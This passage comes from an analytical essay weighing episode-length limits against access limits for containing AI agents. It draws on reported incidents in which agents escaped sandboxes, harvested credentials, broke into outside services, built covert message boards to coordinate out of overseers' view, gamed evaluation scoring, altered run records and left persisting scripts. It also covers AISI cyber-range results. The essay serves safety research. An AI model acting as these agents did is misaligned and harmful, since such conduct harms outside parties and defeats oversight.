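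Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. The runs were long, so monitoring would have had plenty of time to work.

### How long the runs lasted

Each of the runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic has published timelines for three of them, counted in actions:

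| Model | Actions in the run | Contact with the outside | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 1,880 | Reached the internet at action 30 | Published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450 |
| Internal research model | about 1,330 | Began testing whether the internet was real at action 597 | Broke into an outside system between actions 772 and 1,028 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 2,070 | Found the real company at about action 1,816 | Had downloaded all the email addresses by action 1,861 |

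The best guide for the other companies' models is Irregular's remark that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

These figures support limiting duration more strongly than the deleted databases did. A cap of 700 actions would have ended all three runs before the harm in the table, although Mythos 5 would already have tried to get money online. The cap would also have worked without anyone knowing that the connection was open, which is an advantage over restricting access. Access restrictions failed here because two companies were mistaken about what they had restricted.

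But the cap would have ruined the exercises. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the practice machine, as it was supposed to, and hadn't finished. Once it found the real company, it needed only about 45 more to download every user's email address. An agent that came across the same company at the start could have downloaded the addresses in an episode of fifty actions.

The late timing may also be due more to failure than to the length of the run. Opus 4.7 looked elsewhere after its attacks on the practice machine had failed, and the research model did so after its target had shut down. A reward seeker that can't succeed honestly has a reason to try even a very unlikely route to its reward. A longer run gives a task more time to break, but an agent might go outside the sandbox within a few actions if the exercise was broken from the start. Anthropic therefore also asks its partners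 to check that each exercise has a solution.

Mythos 5 is an exception to this pattern. It was on the internet by action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69, but it needed a PyPI account to publish anything. Getting the account and publishing the package took more than 1,300 further actions.

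## How a longer episode can yield more access

The best objection to the claim that access matters more than duration is that an agent's access can grow during an episode, as it did when Mythos 5 acquired a PyPI account. A developer who lengthens the episode may therefore widen the agent's access without granting it any new permissions.

### Ways to gain access

Most ways of gaining access take time. An agent can search for credentials, as the PocketOS agent did before it found the token. It can earn money and buy extra computing power. It can also wear people down, as the researcher did with Ash. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, the agent that was pressuring a software volunteer edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and considered returning under a new identity, according to Scientific American. In a short episode it would have had only one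 try. An agent can also start a program that keeps collecting information while it does something else.

These gains can build on one another, since a password may open a machine that holds more passwords. The agent's access at the start may therefore be a poor guide to what it can use an hour later. The relevant measure is the access it could have before the episode ends, meaning its reachable capabilities within that time limit.

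The simple model already counts harm that depends on access gained during the episode, so two agents that start with the same permissions can have very different values of $H$ if one of them can more easily gain further access. An agent that holds a powerful credential at the time of an accident may have it because the episode was long enough for the agent to obtain it, so an investigator who blames the agent's access may be overlooking the effect of duration.

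To test the objection, one would give agents the same starting access and vary how long they can work.

### Cyber ranges at different budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come close to doing this with its *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for an agent to attack. One, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts every attempt with access to the network, and most of what it gains afterwards is further access.

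AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026 for attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. The models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, and AISI expects Mythos Preview would have gone further with a larger one.

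No model that AISI tested finished this range with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July. That is 375 times the 80,000 tokens that Song and colleagues allow for a training example in coding. A limit of 80,000 tokens would therefore have been an effective safeguard against an attack like this one, even though the agent began inside the network.

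AISI found the same pattern on narrower cybersecurity tasks. It measures a model by its 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised one recent model's horizon on the same tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task requires rises roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task.

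However, a larger token budget allows both more actions and more reasoning before each one, and these results can't separate the two effects. The Last Ones also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, each extra hour would give defenders another chance to notice the attack, so extra time may produce less access than it did in the test.

This second caveat is weaker than it was in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

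A fixed limit that keeps one model from gaining much access may be far too high for its successor. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Mythos Preview also completed all six narrow tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens.

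Longer episodes probably help an agent more with gaining technical access than with gaining influence over people. AISI found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and very little when feedback is weak. An agent that tries a password learns at once whether it works, but an agent trying to win someone's trust may wait days for a sign of success.

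### Notes for later agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents gained access over a much longer period than any one of them ran. OpenAI's technical report traces the Hugging Face break-in back to May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. The agent could use Artifactory, an internal service that supplied many agents with software packages, and on May 12 it left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

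The next day other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the service, so they could do this without breaking into anything. The notes grew into a message board, and by May 26 agents had used information from it to get onto the internet. A month later they had administrator rights over Artifactory.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation that caused it. On July 4 the agents' activity overwhelmed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential and built a replacement. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* explains that OpenAI also wiped the message board in the process, without knowing it existed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By the next day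 the agents had internet access again and a new message board that used a different method.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to improve their score on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws.

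### One run and many runs

OpenAI's July runs, like Anthropic's, were evaluations and not training episodes, although the first notes came from training. The case still gives some idea of what an agent can achieve in a single run and what took many runs.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the period from July 7 to July 13 at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents had budgets that let them run for many days. (The investigators had so much to read that they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they warn that its summaries may contain errors or be too charitable.)

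One agent, on its own, found working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on the morning of July 10. Around 4:40 the next morning, 19 hours later in the same run, it figured out how to make Hugging Face's servers return data that was supposed to stay private. A limit of 12 hours per run would have stopped it before the second discovery.

OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, but running time wasn't the only cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for help, however long it could run.

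Agents also passed some gains from one run to the next. The agent that started the July board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for the first agent's notes, received them, and went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Some agents near the end of their budgets left scripts that sent information about the scoring to the board after their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of these results alone.

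The payroll example takes sixty actions, so two episodes of forty actions each are enough if the first agent saves what it has learned and the second starts from there. More generally, if everything carries over, $N$ episodes of $T$ actions can reach whatever one episode of $NT$ actions can. A cap on each episode limits what a series of episodes can reach only if the developers also erase what each episode leaves behind, including accounts on other companies' systems.

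It is easy to miss something that an earlier agent left behind. In a separate evaluation on July 19, a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights. Scientific American reports that agents in AISI's July test also left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

Training can also carry habits from one episode to later ones, so wiping the service removed the messages but not what the model had learned. The main model in the break-in had trained during the weeks when the first board was available. OpenAI found that agents sometimes learned to improvise such channels in training, and that training then reinforced the habit. This probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

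Ending runs had some effect. At about 1:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process killed them. The main coordinators of the attack were among them, and activity on the board fell sharply. But the remaining agents still had the stolen credentials, and about a day later they downloaded Hugging Face's source code.

### Would an on-episode reward seeker leave notes?

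An on-episode reward seeker has a reason to ask for help if another agent might answer before its own episode ends. It has no reason to help others unless doing so benefits it within the episode. If OpenAI's agents had all been pure on-episode reward seekers, the board would presumably have contained many requests for help and little help given freely.

Many agents contributed freely to the group, and some ran experiments for it that could have ruined their own task. Often, though, these volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer in a forbidden way, and so had little to lose. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent invented the scripts that reported on the scoring, but removed its own script shortly before submitting because it endangered the agent's score. Others described their actions as altruistic, and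 a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings.

These agents are therefore a poor guide to how much access pure on-episode reward seekers would accumulate across episodes. The pure kind would probably accumulate less, mostly by accident or through trades. A beyond-episode reward seeker would have a strong reason to leave notes for its successors, and Woodruff and Mallen think nearly half of near-future reward seekers may be beyond-episode ones.

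### Limits that lengthen

A nominal limit on an agent's horizon can also fail because the agent cares about what happens after its episode ends. Carlsmith describes a model that wants a stored reward never to change. That model would benefit from a hidden account, or from a program that kept guarding the number after the episode. Carlsmith concludes that the more people are reassured by an agent's limited horizon, the more they need to make sure that the limit holds.

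OpenAI's agents had a milder version of this concern. They believed a scorer would read the record of their run after they finished, so some tried to alter that record or plan for what would happen after they submitted. Even an agent that cares only about its score can care about what happens after its last action.

An agent's horizon could also lengthen if one copy of a model picked up an ambitious goal during deployment, as Mallen fears in Redwood Research's essay on risks from fitness-seekers. He suggests this might happen by chance, because someone gave the copy a very ambitious task, or because the copy notices that nobody is giving out rewards any more and starts to reflect on what it wants instead.

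The new goal could then spread through memory files, chat channels or shared code. A copy that wants something in the distant future gains by recruiting others, whereas a copy that wants reward now has little reason to defend its outlook or pass it on. Long-term goals might therefore prevail even if they started in one copy out of thousands. As an example of a trait spreading in roughly this way, Mallen cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

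Mallen considers this the most plausible way for AI agents inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though he adds that every way he can think of is implausible at present. The OpenAI case gives the idea some support. During the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in, usually soon after arriving, although they recognized that it was outside their task. But the plan that spread was for cheating on a test, and the agents mostly joined because they expected the results to be useful to them and their peers, which is very different from having a lasting desire for power.

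Shorter episodes would do little against this kind of spread, because once a copy has acquired a long-term goal, that goal extends past the end of its episode. Mallen first suggests limiting the channels between copies, which restricts access. He also proposes tests in which a team playing the misaligned AI controls only a small fraction of a model's actions and tries to cause a failure elsewhere.

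### The episode an agent believes it is in

An agent acts on its beliefs about the episode, and those beliefs may be wrong. Mallen writes that the risk from on-episode reward seekers depends a lot on how big they believe the episode is. Suppose an agent has a forty-action task within a month-long project. If it thinks the episode ends with the task, it gains nothing by using ten of those actions to create an account it could use afterward. But if it thinks its reward depends on how the project turns out, the account may be worth creating.

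A developer could therefore run short episodes and still get some of the behavior of long ones. Conversely, an agent that works for a month may behave like a series of short-sighted agents if it expects a separate reward for each small task. This is another reason for Mallen's advice to assign small tasks, which may affect what the agent believes as well as what it has time to do.

Within hours of starting the July board, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any of their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these answers. But the agents mistakenly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they kept going, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check.

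An agent's beliefs about how long its episode will last affect only what it tries to do. An agent that expects a longer episode will waste some effort on preparations it never gets to use if the software stops it after forty actions and erases everything.

### What the starting access exposes

More time lets an agent gain more access only if there is a route to it from where the agent starts. The Last Ones had weak defenses and a planted route through the network. If the agent had started on a machine with no connection to the rest of the network, it couldn't have gone any further, even with 100 million tokens.

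A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent starts with one credential, needs 20 actions to exploit each credential it holds, and finds $b$ new ones on average each time. If $b$ is below 1, the search eventually runs dry, and the expected number of credentials it ever holds is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}.$$

With $b = 0.5$ that comes to two, whether the episode has a thousand actions or a million. With $b = 2$ the agent holds five credentials after 40 actions and 101 after 1,000. It keeps gaining more until there are none left to find, so the length of the episode determines how much access it gets.

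Developers can lower $b$ by keeping credentials out of files and giving each credential as little access as possible, but they can't determine $b$ from a list of permissions alone. When AISI tested its own research platform in 2026, it found that an agent with an ordinary user's access could raise its own privileges and reach other people's data through a misconfiguration that AISI calls creative and non-obvious. One model found the whole attack for less than £150 in tokens. AISI has fixed the fault, so a later agent with the same permissions and budget would have to find another way.

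The value of $b$ also depends on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models faced the same network in Zero Energy, and only the Astra models found a way through. This weakens the reply somewhat, because a later agent may gain more access from a starting point where today's agent cannot.

Running time limits harm more than access does when the agent starts with little access, each gain leads to another, and serious harm is possible only at the end. A takeover would probably follow this pattern, as The Last Ones did for any agent with fewer than 30 million tokens. The time limit must also cover the whole effort, so nothing useful to the agent can carry over from one episode to the next. A developer who suspects a security gap but can't find it has a particularly good reason to keep episodes short.

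Duration limits harm less than access does when the agent can take the harmful action at the start or within a few steps. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation, and the assistant used this to remove a stranger from the list. Any episode long enough to book a class would probably have been long enough for that. Duration also matters little when the agent can't use its access to gain more, however many actions it takes.

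In OpenAI's case both limits failed, and the failure of one made the other worse. Some agents could run for days, which gave them time to find the openings, and they could write to a shared service, which let later agents use what they had found. If OpenAI had given each agent its own storage and erased it at the end of the run, the agents that arrived on July 8 would have had to start again without the others' help. A strict time limit with the same shared service would have stopped some agents sooner, but the next agent could still have read their notes.
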